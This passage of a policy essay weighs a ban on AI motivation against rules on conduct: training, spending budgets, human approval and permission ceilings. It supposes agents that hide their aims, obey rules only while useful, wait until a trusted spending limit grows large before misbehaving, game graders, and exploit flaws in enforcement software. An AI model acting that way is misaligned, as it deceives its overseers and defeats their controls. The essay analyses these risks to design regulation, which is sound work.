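Developers can also **train agents to behave better**, as Samyani and Jozdien did, and regulators could require evidence of such training as part of a licence. Of the narrower rules, this one conflicts most directly with a ban, because the strict training rule forbids the method. A supporter of the ban can reply that nobody knows whether a model trained this way has become honest or has learned to give answers that look honest to a grader. That is a good reason not to rely on the training alone, but it only weakly supports prohibiting it in models that developers will train by reinforcement learning anyway.

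### Policing conduct or motive

All of these rules except the last concern what a system does or is able to do. Breaches of such rules are easier to prove, because a court can establish that an agent spent £900 on a £200 budget without deciding what the agent wanted. The same spending limit can apply to a ten-line script, a language model or a human clerk, and it restricts the damage from goals that nobody knew about. The law usually treats people this way too. Wanting to rob a bank is legal, but the police may act once someone starts preparing to do it.

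Supporters of a ban reply that punishing harmful acts works with people because a bank robber can't disable the police. A system able to hide its aims might obey every rule for as long as obeying was useful, and its first offence might be irreversible, in which case liability would come too late. Requiring human approval would fail if the system had learned to write convincing proposals.

Budgets and permissions work better, since they apply before anything has gone wrong, but people tend to relax them for a system with a good record. If a company starts an agent at £200 and doubles its limit after every 100 jobs without a fault, the limit reaches £204,800 after 1,000 jobs and about £210 million after 2,000. An untrustworthy agent that waited for a high limit before misbehaving would have the same record until then as a trustworthy one. A regulator could reduce this danger by setting ceilings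 that no agent can raise through good behaviour, though a sufficiently capable system might still find a flaw in the software that enforces them.

A ban on motive is also hard to enforce against the same system, because an inspector who can't detect a hidden aim can't enforce a law against having one. The rule about training avoids this problem because it forbids a method, and so applies before there is a system that could hide an aim. But it is another rule about conduct, in this case the developer's.

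A ban on giving machines motivation would be easiest to enforce on the largest training runs, where a few companies use equipment that inspectors can count. The hardest person to enforce it on would be someone who downloads a legal model and trains it for a few more hours. In that case, a government could rely on little except the limits that banks, airlines and other services place on what any agent can do.
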